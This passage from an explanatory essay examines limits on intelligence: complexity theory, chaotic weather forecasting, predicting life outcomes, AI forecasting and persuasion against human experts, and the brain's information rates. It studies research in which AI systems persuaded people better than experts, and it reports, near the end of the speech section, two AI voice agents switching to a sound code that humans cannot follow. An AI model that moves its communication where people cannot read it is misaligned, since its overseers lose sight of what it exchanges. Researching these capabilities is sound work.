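Naam's figure also seems wrong on his own assumptions. Suppose a team at level 1 builds a machine at level 2. That machine does twice as much work in the same time, so its successor should reach level 2√2, or about 2.83. Later generations would reach 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching but never reaching level 4. Naam's broader claim, that improvement would level off, is therefore right in this model. But the limit exists only because every generation has the same time and hardware, which is the assumption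 Gwern attacks. If each generation had twice the computing power of the last, the levels would eventually double every generation. Naam's claim would be stronger if the difficulty doubled with each level, because doubling the computing power would then add only one level.

Gwern's strongest point is that useful answers rarely have to be exact, and useful methods rarely have to handle the worst case. No known method is guaranteed to quickly find the shortest route through a long list of cities, but researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities in one case. By 2007, they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot to follow if it is bad at finding its way.

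His argument from constant factors is weaker. Complexity theory ignores how fast a machine performs each step, and better code and hardware can make a program thousands of times faster. If the time needed grows as the square of the problem's size, a program that runs a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times larger. But if the time doubles with each added item, as in the search through on/off switches, the same speed-up allows only about 20 more items. The complexity argument therefore holds up well for exact solutions to the hardest problems.

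It is strongest in cryptography, where people choose problems because they are hard to solve. Even there, Gwern notes, the US National Security Agency often avoided solving these problems by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables or exploiting faulty software.

Like Hutter, Gwern argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. For example, a delivery company with a profit margin of a few percent gains a lot from cutting its costs by 1%. The argument is convincing for competitions and for gains that accumulate, but it concerns the rewards of being slightly better, so it doesn't show that a mind could be much better. Gwern concludes that we can infer little from complexity classes about how capable an agent can be, and that deriving a limit would require a much more detailed analysis of particular tasks and resources.

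### What limited resources predict about people

In 2020 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a research method called resource-rational analysis. Researchers using it assume that people make the best use of limited time and mental effort, work out how they would behave if so, and compare that prediction with what people actually do.

Ortega and Braun's formula gives some predictions of this kind. If the two options are worth 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, a person with β = 2 should choose the better one 98% of the time instead of 88%, because the choice is worth more thought. If they are worth 1 and 0.9, the same person should choose the better one only 55% of the time, but each mistake loses only 0.1. Habit should matter most when people are rushed. If the options are worth 1 and 0 but a person's habits favour the worse one by 9 to 1, that person should choose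 the better one about 86% of the time at β = 4, but only 45% at β = 2.

Lieder and Griffiths explain some well-known biases in the same way. People who estimate a quantity after seeing an unrelated number tend to give an answer too close to that number. This bias could result from a sensible strategy of starting at that number and adjusting the estimate until further adjustment isn't worth the effort. If so, the bias should grow when time is short and shrink when accuracy is better rewarded.

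Almost any behaviour can look optimal if researchers choose how much time and effort to assume thinking takes after seeing the results. For a fair test, they have to measure that time and effort separately or predict how behaviour will change when thinking takes more or less of them.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) object in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that even if people don't have to calculate the best use of their limited resources because evolution supplies good strategies, evolution's search for those strategies may itself be intractable. If it is, people may think well below the best their brains could do, even on problems that humans have faced for thousands of generations.

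## Weather, life outcomes and persuasion: limits set by the world

Even a mind with unlimited time and the best possible program makes mistakes when it lacks the facts it needs. The irreducible error of a prediction is the error that the best possible predictor would still make with the information available. This error can shrink when the predictor learns more about the world, unlike the failures that every computable predictor has on some sequence. For example, high-speed footage of a coin leaving the thumb might allow a much better guess about how it will land than anyone could make the day before. Anyone who calls an error irreducible therefore has to say what information the predictor is allowed to have.

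### How chaos limits a forecast

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every T days, a starting error e₀ grows to e₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size anyone can tolerate, e_max, which happens after

t = T log₂(e_max/e₀).

Suppose a forecaster has a perfect weather model, knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. The error can double five times before the forecast becomes useless. If it doubles every 1.5 days, the forecast lasts 7.5 days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate allow about ten more doublings, or 15 more days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 15.

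In this kind of system, the forecast horizon has no upper limit, but extending it soon requires impractical gains in measurement accuracy. To forecast a year ahead, the same forecaster would need measurements more than 10⁷¹ times as accurate.

### Why better measurements may stop helping

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made chaos famous with a simple model in 1963. In 1969 he went further and proposed that in fluids such as the atmosphere, any error in the starting state, however small, makes a forecast worthless within a fixed time. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that this happens because small motions change faster than large ones. Errors in the position of a storm system double in about three days, those in a single cloud double sooner, and those in the turbulence below the cloud sooner still.

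The standard theory of turbulence gives a rough idea of how much sooner. According to *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), air in an eddy, or swirl, of size ℓ moves at a speed proportional to ℓ^(1/3). The time the eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, which is proportional to ℓ^(2/3), so an eddy half as wide turns over in 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, of the time. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* presents Lorenz's argument that errors in eddies of one size spoil the forecast for eddies twice as wide after a delay proportional to this turnover time.

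Suppose errors in eddies 500 km wide take 5 days to spoil the forecast for a storm system 1,000 km wide. If forecasters measure those eddies perfectly and make errors only in eddies 250 km wide, they gain the 3.15 days that these errors take to reach the 500 km eddies. Halving the size again gains 1.98 days, and then 1.25. If T is the first delay, the total can never exceed

T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T,

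which is about 13.5 days here. Once the only errors are in eddies about 1 km wide, the forecast lasts 13.4 days, and all further improvements together would add about three hours. The horizon is an unreached limit, because any error at all leaves it below 13.5 days.

The sum is finite only because the delays shrink. In an idealised two-dimensional fluid, every eddy takes about as long to turn over, so the total grows without limit, as *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) explains. This matters because the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that the model combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that doesn't suit such flow. Later turbulence models supported his conclusion, but nobody has proved it for the full equations of fluid motion. Palmer connects the question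 to an unsolved problem about those equations, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize.

Three other scientists objected in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* that a real butterfly can't cause a tornado, because friction between air molecules destroys such a small disturbance. They may well be right about butterflies, but forecasters also fail to measure many clouds and gusts that are far too large for friction to destroy at once. In the example above, eddies wider than 1 km account for nearly all of the delay.

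### The two-week limit in weather models

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for this limit in the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which divides the globe into cells about 9 km wide. They ran groups of ten forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The forecasts in a group started from slightly different states. In some groups the differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the weather on that date, and in others they were a tenth as large.

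With realistic differences in the starting state, the forecasts stayed useful for about 10 days. With the smaller differences, they stayed useful for 13 to 15 days, and by day 14 or 15 the forecasts in a group differed from one another about as much as randomly chosen weather for the season. One forecast for 8 January 2016 predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. In reality, northern Europe was unusually cold and most of the United States was near normal. The model's main forecast, which started from almost the same state, also missed the European cold, but its weather map was very different from the first forecast's.

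The tenfold improvement gained 3 to 5 days, which is what the doubling formula predicts if errors double every 1 to 1.5 days. Further improvements are where Lorenz's claim makes a difference. Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the error with

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b is the rate at which small processes such as thunderstorms add new error. If b is zero, a small error grows exponentially and the doubling formula applies. If b is above zero, the error starts growing even when ε is zero, so it reaches any given size within a fixed time. On the fitted curve, improving measurements beyond the first factor of ten might gain only hours or even minutes.

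The limit is shorter for smaller patterns. Forecasts failed within 3 days for patterns less than 200 km wide and within 10 days for patterns less than 1,000 km wide.

These experiments compare a model with itself, so they measure how fast errors grow in the model. They also cover only two short periods. An American model with 3 km cells gave similar results, but Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of simulations with it. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) responds to two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, who questioned the team's methods. Forecasts can still clearly improve before they reach two weeks. Useful forecasts lasted about 7 days in the late 1980s, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's starting errors would add two days to the present 10.

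### A month of accurate weather, with hindsight

GraphCast is an AI weather model that Google DeepMind trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. It predicts the weather six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the input for the next. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested how far ahead GraphCast could predict the weather with better starting conditions.

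They took 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, and adjusted the values to reduce it. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the values to fit the next 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard for large-scale pressure patterns.

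Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method needs the following month's weather to find the right starting values. Suppose someone writes 1,024 letters, each predicting a different ten-day sequence of rises and falls in a share price. One letter will be right every day, but nobody could have picked it out on the first day. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way of finding the right starting values in advance.

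They argue that because the values exist, large-scale weather must be predictable for longer than two weeks. The comparison with the letters makes this argument look a little weaker than it is. The starting values contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they reproduce, so they can't simply store the answer. But they could still differ from the real weather on the first day in a way that happens to cancel GraphCast's errors. The same values reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, by only 21% after four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

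A second experiment casts more doubt on the argument. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting values fixed and adjusted GraphCast to fit each period of weather. This reduced the ten-day error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting values. A large gain from adjusting the starting values therefore doesn't show that errors in the original values caused the forecast error. When they accepted only changes to the starting values that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, GraphCast's gain fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they are unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, and they suspect that some of it may be overfitting, which means that the adjustments fit details of one stretch of weather and wouldn't improve forecasts of any other.

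### Whether AI weather models understate error growth

AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the difference between two starting states a thousand times smaller than normal. In a physics-based model, the difference grew very quickly at first, as expected from Lorenz's argument. The AI model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this fast growth.

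Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained networks on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times as accurately as one trained on the full data. But errors grew about eight times more slowly in that network than in the system it imitated. The network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors they cause.

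Pangu-Weather shows the same pattern. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that predicts 1 hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days. But small errors in the 1-hour version grow much more like they do in physics-based models. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* that other stable AI models also smooth out noise that researchers add to their inputs.

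Leaving out small motions is sensible for a ten-day forecast, but it makes a model a poor guide to the limit, because those motions can affect the real weather whether or not a model includes them. Vonich and Hakim reply that small errors may have little effect on large weather systems, in which case slow error growth would be realistic. Their best evidence is that GraphCast followed the real weather, not just another run of the same model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn against assuming that physics-based models are right wherever they disagree with machine-learning models. But GraphCast followed the real weather only with hindsight, so the limit of about two weeks has better support, though nobody has proved it.

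### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Researchers have no equations for people's lives like those for the weather, so they have to estimate the limit by trying to make predictions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers then checked the predictions against outcomes the teams had not seen.

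They scored the predictions by R², the share of the squared error that a prediction removes compared with guessing the average for everyone. Perfect predictions score 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

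Since so many teams tried so many methods, a cleverer analysis of the same data would probably not have helped much. But the remaining error isn't necessarily irreducible. Suppose the data explain 20% of the variation in grades. Another 30% might depend on facts that a teacher could have supplied but the survey didn't cover, and 20% on patterns too subtle to learn from 4,000 families. The last 30% might depend on events after age nine, such as an illness or a new friend. The teams would have got the same score if those three shares had been 5%, 5% and 70%, so the score doesn't show how large each share is.

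Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their outcomes had been hard to predict. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), they concluded that we should expect many such outcomes to stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex methods. Interviews can reveal causes that a survey missed, but they can't show how much each cause contributes across thousands of families. The challenge is therefore strong evidence that predictions from that survey have a limit, but weak evidence that a mind able to follow a child's life closely would have one too.

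### Can AI forecast world events much better than people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, skilled people are already close to the limit that irreducible error sets on such tasks.

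Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from its ForecastBench test, adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best AI model scored 0.101.

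People were therefore slightly ahead. AI models have improved a lot since then, and the institute projected, with wide uncertainty, that they would catch up around late 2026. Catching up would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't pull far ahead.

We can't judge how much forecasters could still improve without knowing the best possible score. Suppose every question concerns an event that has a 90% chance of happening, given everything anyone could find out. A perfect forecaster says 90% each time and gets an average score of 0.09. Someone who scores 0.10 is typically only 10 percentage points away from the perfect forecast. If the best possible score were 0.02, the same person would typically be 28 points away, and a better forecaster could do much better. Nobody knows the best possible score for real political questions, so the claim that people are close to it is still a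 guess.

### Can AI persuade much better than people?

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. They were also nearly three times as effective as the professional canvassers at raising real donations.

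A threefold advantage is large, but it is weak evidence of how far persuasion can go. If a canvasser raised an average of 20 pence per conversation and an AI system raised 60, most people might still give nothing.

The advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Earlier studies suggest the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes research in which AI persuaded people mostly through facts, while studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to the individual adds much.

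So the apparent limit on persuasion was partly a limit on how fast one person can find facts and type them. A team of people researching and writing together might close some of the gap, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about teams. The tie at equal speed could mean that both sides were close to the most a conversation of that length can achieve, but they could also have been equally persuasive and both far from that limit.

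Narayanan and Kapoor also limited their claim to persuading people to act against their own interests. People who change their minds about a political issue or give to a charity they are glad to support aren't doing that. The experiments therefore count against the broader idea that AI can't greatly exceed trained people at persuasion, at least in written conversation. They don't test whether AI could talk people into something that would clearly harm them, which they would have good reasons to refuse no matter how many facts it presented.

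## The human brain: its size, its energy and its output in bits per second

In the persuasion experiments, coached experts could match an AI system once it had to write at human speed. That speed depends on the brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and, by one estimate, produces only about 10 bits of useful output a second. Physics allows far more output from the same mass and power. Some of the brain's limits would slow any thinking machine, while others apply only to neurons or only to people.

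### Why a bigger brain isn't simply better

A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows don't seem any smarter (Douglas Fox, *The Limits of Intelligence*, Scientific American, 2011). One reason is that a bigger body needs more brain for routine work, such as handling touch and controlling muscles. Across mammals, brain mass rises roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so a mammal 16 times as heavy as another has a brain about 8 times as heavy. The human brain is 7.5 times as large as this rule predicts, a bottlenose dolphin's is 5.3 times as large, and an ox's is half as large.

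In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons. A rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only about 60% more neurons. Primate neurons stay nearly the same size in larger brains, so a primate brain with twice the mass has roughly twice as many. A human brain contains about 100 billion neurons, and a rodent brain would have to weigh 45 kilograms to hold that many.

Distance limits even brains built on the primate plan. A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon, and wider axons carry signals faster. But doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises the speed by only about 40%. If a brain doubles in width, its volume grows eightfold and signals have twice as far to travel. To arrive as soon as before, they must travel twice as fast, which requires axons four times as wide. Each axon is also twice as long, so its volume is 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times what it was.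 Even if the number of axons stays the same, they take up four times as large a share of the brain.

Bigger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to make up for the longer distances signals travel. Most neurons connect within specialised areas, with few long links between those areas. The long links seem to matter, because in two studies from 2009, people whose brain areas communicated more directly tended to have higher IQs or better working memory. However, one of the studies tested only 29 people, and neither shows that the direct links caused the difference.

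More recent work suggests that brains cope with delay fairly well. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their main electrical rhythms kept similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that a few thick, fast axons carry the signals that have to arrive on time. In the example above, thickening 1% of the axons increases the space needed by only about 15%. So delay makes each increase in brain size less useful, but it doesn't set a maximum size.

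### Why neurons can't shrink much further

Smaller neurons, packed more closely, would shorten the connections. But neurons make their signals with ion channels, tiny valves that let charged atoms through the cell's surface, and heat makes these channels open and close at random. A neuron gets a reliable signal by combining many channels, so that the randomness averages out. A thinner axon has fewer channels and therefore more noise.

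The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. At that size, a single channel that opens by accident can set off a signal. Fox reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Channels that resisted heat better would help, but they would take more energy to open.

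### What the signals cost

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the energy the body needs at rest. Most of that energy goes to communication. According to Fox, communication accounts for 80% of the energy used in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a newer estimate that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

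Neurons save energy by firing rarely. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025) gives an average of about one signal a second for each neuron in the cortex, and attributes more than half of the brain's energy use to producing signals. If neurons fired ten times as often, the brain would need at least 110 watts instead of 20, which is more than the roughly 100 watts the whole body uses at rest.

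Speeding up a single axon is also wasteful, because its energy use rises with the square of the rate at which it sends information. Doubling the rate quadruples the energy use, while adding a second axon at the old rate only doubles it. A brain with little energy available therefore does better with a huge number of slow neurons than with a few fast ones.

Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead. The figures on axons, noise and energy support his view, since each shows that further improvement gets harder and none shows a size at which it must stop.

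### Which limits would apply to another material

Birth and diet limit the size of human brains in particular. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and people have to find enough food to supply the brain's energy. If a brain twice the size used twice the energy, an adult would need about 20% more energy at rest. A newborn, whose brain takes 65% of its resting energy, would need 65% more. Our ancestors may not have been able to find that much extra food, but many people today could, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large to fit through the pelvis.

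Evolution also limits the brain, because it can only modify existing parts. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision, smell and navigation. Fox suggests that life may have arrived at an optimal design. If so, the design is optimal for things made of neurons, and we can infer little from it about what other materials could do.

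Distance, noise and energy limit every material, but they limit neurons unusually early. In 2011 Fox expected transistors to become unpredictable at about 10 nanometres, when a single stray atom starts to matter. The thinnest usable axon is at least 15 times wider. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second and cross a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. In that time, light travels 450 kilometres. The brain also uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing bits. A mind made of something else could therefore have many more parts, in much closer contact, before it reached the same limits.

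### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human perception, thought and action all run at about 10 bits a second.

Their measure is the number of bits needed to specify what a person does, leaving out variations that make no difference to the task:

I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) is the entropy of the person's possible actions in the next second. H(A|C), which counts as noise, is the entropy that would remain for someone who knew the task and everything the person had done so far. If a typist presses the wrong key, the result changes, but pressing the right key a millisecond late doesn't affect it.

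A skilled typist copies about 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that Shannon put its entropy at only about 1 bit per character. The typist's rate is therefore

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

If 10 bits a second is the limit, the same person should type only about two random letters a second. Zheng and Meister say typists do slow down sharply on random text.

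Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate of human output. To separate looking from moving, Zheng and Meister use a contest in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes 65 bits. (The preprint gives 10¹⁶ arrangements, apparently a misprint, but 65 bits is right.) Tommy Cherry, who set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, and spent the other 7.3 seconds solving it. If his hands had been the bottleneck, solving the cube should have taken far longer than studying it.

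| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights up | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft | 10 |
| Moving the hand quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
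| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These figures are rough. The Tetris figure looks like a mistake. A piece has 36 possible placements, which is 5.2 bits, so placing three or four pieces a second gives 16 to 21 bits a second. The reading figure may be too high. Xie and Alanwar give an average speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits a second using the same calculation as for the typist.

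The tenfold range is small compared with the differences between people and machines. It matters more if 10 bits a second is meant as an upper limit, because a limit has to hold for the fastest activity as well as the typical one. On these numbers, about 50 bits a second is a safer upper figure for deliberate activity. Nobody has derived even that figure from the structure of the brain, so a new task could exceed it.

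It would also be wrong to call any of these rates a channel capacity in Shannon's sense. In the lamp experiments that the psychologist William Hick reported in 1952, reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. At 5 bits a second, each doubling of the number of lamps adds one bit and 0.2 seconds. Hick took this pattern as evidence of a channel working at a constant rate. The psychologist Donald Laming objected that Shannon's theorem depends on coding many messages together, while Hick's subjects responded to one lamp at a time. Christie, Johnson and Schrater (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, show that a simpler process can produce the same pattern. Their simulated observer watches noisy neurons and answers once it is confident enough. The 10 bits a second are best understood as an information rate that people reach,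 and there is no proof that a better way of presenting the task couldn't raise it.

### A hundred million times more comes in

A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can send about 270 bits a second. With 6 million cones, one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and compare it with the brain's output of 10 bits a second, a ratio of 100 million to 1.

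The ratio depends a lot on where it is measured. The optic nerve has about a million axons. If each fires 50 times a second and each signal carries 2 bits, the nerve transmits at most 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig eyes. That figure lowers the ratio to a million.

The comparison also measures input and output by different standards. The input figure counts everything the cones could signal, including an unchanging wall, while the output figure counts only choices that affect the task. By the output standard, the typist's eyes also take in only about 10 useful bits a second. The brain still has to find those bits among the rest, and Zheng and Meister are right that nobody has explained in detail how it does so. But the ratio of 100 million measures how much the brain discards and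 doesn't show that thought is 100 million times slower than it could be.

### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that Zheng and Meister had omitted the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Someone who trips on a kerb and stays upright, for example, adjusts dozens of muscles in a fraction of a second without deciding to. Sauerbrei found Zheng and Meister's argument about conscious tasks convincing. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, later published the objection as a Comment. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, the objection is that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

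How much more it carries is hard to say. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, from 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, recorded 10 times a second. This assumes that every joint is equally likely to be in any position a tenth of a second later. If each joint instead stays where it is 90% of the time and otherwise moves one step in either direction, the description takes about 80 bits a second. Much of that could still be noise or simple mechanics, such as an arm swinging under its own weight, but real joints also have far more than 10 positions.

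When researchers measure movement against a clear goal, the rates are low. In the psychologist Paul Fitts's experiments in the 1950s, practised people moved their hands between targets as fast as they could and reached only 10 to 12 bits a second. But hitting a target is the kind of deliberate task that Sauerbrei accepts. The corrections that keep a walker upright on rough ground are harder to measure, because it isn't clear which of them count as signal. So far, the estimate applies to deliberate thought and action, and the rate for the whole body remains unknown.

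The same doubt applies to another of Zheng and Meister's conclusions. They calculate that a person who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4 gigabytes. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and at 5 bits each they could store about 10,000 times as much. If that is right, storage space doesn't limit human knowledge. But the 10-bit rate comes largely from tasks with symbols and explicit choices, and people who learn to ride a bicycle may absorb a great deal that such tests don't measure.

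### Why people do one thing at a time

People have only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider lines of play one by one, although examining many at once would give them a great advantage. A thousand trains of thought at 10 bits a second each would come to 10,000 bits a second.

A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the reason. Zheng and Meister describe a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies.

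Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister suggest that human thought follows one plan at a time because brains evolved to steer bodies. An animal is in one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so its brain had no use for several plans at once. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister adds that the hard part may be switching between tasks. A driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer, and each glance requires a different 10 bits. Rearranging the brain's connections every few tenths of a second might take most of the neurons that seem idle.

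Neither idea has much direct evidence yet. If either is right, the limit comes from how brains are organised, and a mind organised differently could exceed it. Computers already do, and programs that play StarCraft against people can act so much faster than their opponents that organisers slow them down to make the contest fair.

### How much speech carries

Speech is the main channel between people, and it conveys information at a similar rate across languages. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second on average. People speak some languages much faster than others, but the faster languages carry less information per syllable. For example, eight syllables a second at 5 bits each convey 40 bits a second, the same as five syllables a second at 8 bits each.

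In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) found only about a third of that rate. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was in nearly 55,000 12-word stretches of recorded English conversation, given what the speakers had said in the previous half minute or so. The words carried an average of 4.04 bits each, and people spoke about 3.3 words a second, which makes 13.2 bits a second.

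The difference comes mainly from context. A word with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Suppose "protein" makes up one in every 16,000 words of English. Someone who hears it without any context gains about 14 bits. If the conversation is about why fish is healthy, the probability of "protein" at the right point in the sentence might be 1 in 8, and it then carries only 3 bits. Coupé took little account of this kind of predictability, so his figure is closer to what a listener with almost no context would learn. The lower figure is closer to what someone learns after following the conversation.

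The lower figure, 13 bits per second, could be too high or too low. People who know each other and can see each other's faces may predict better than the model did, which would make the true rate lower. If their attention wanders, they may predict worse, and the rate would be higher. Bergey and DeDeo also stress that 13 is an average for ordinary conversation and that some moments carry much more.

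In their data, people say the same word more slowly when the context makes it less expected, and they often say "um" or "like" just before a surprising word. The mouth makes the same movements either way, so the delay probably comes from finding the word or giving the listener time to take it in, and this may be what sets the pace of speech. Listeners tend to say "yeah" or "mhm" when the speaker has become predictable, and the speaker's next few words usually carry more information. These effects are small compared with other variation in how people talk, but they suggest that speaker and listener adjust the rate together.

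At 13 bits a second, a person would need about 77 years to pass on the 4 gigabytes that a very studious person might learn in a lifetime. People never need to do this, because they already share so much background. Xie and Alanwar compare words to entries in a codebook that both sides hold. They describe an experiment in which a person first identified an abstract figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. After several rounds, the pair just called it the ice skater.

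People can also think they share a codebook when they don't. Among 100 people, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for ordinary nouns such as "penguin", and each person assumed that everyone else shared theirs. Two people can therefore exchange every bit correctly and still misunderstand each other. A faster channel wouldn't fix that by itself, but it would leave more time to ask what the other person meant.

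The rate of speech suits human listeners, but other minds don't need to keep to it. In a demonstration at a programming contest in early 2025, two AI voice agents talked in English until each had confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a modem-like code of sounds that no human could follow.

### What a brain implant could add

Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow to express what the brain contains, and that an implant that reads the brain directly would let people keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

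Jiang separates three meanings of "bandwidth": how much signal the implant records, how much a computer can work out from that signal, and how much the person means to say. An implant with 1,000 electrodes, each sampled 20,000 times a second with 10 bits of precision, records 200 million bits a second. If a computer decodes the person's intended words from that signal at 62 words a minute, the speed researchers reported for a speech implant in 2023, the person expresses about 5 bits a second, or one for every 40 million recorded.

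More electrodes would still help, because the signals are noisy and spread across the brain, and a computer may need an enormous amount of data to identify one intended word reliably. Going from 5 bits a second to the 13 of ordinary conversation would help a paralysed person greatly. A 2021 implant that decoded imagined handwriting produced 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, so these devices are still far from any limit on thought.

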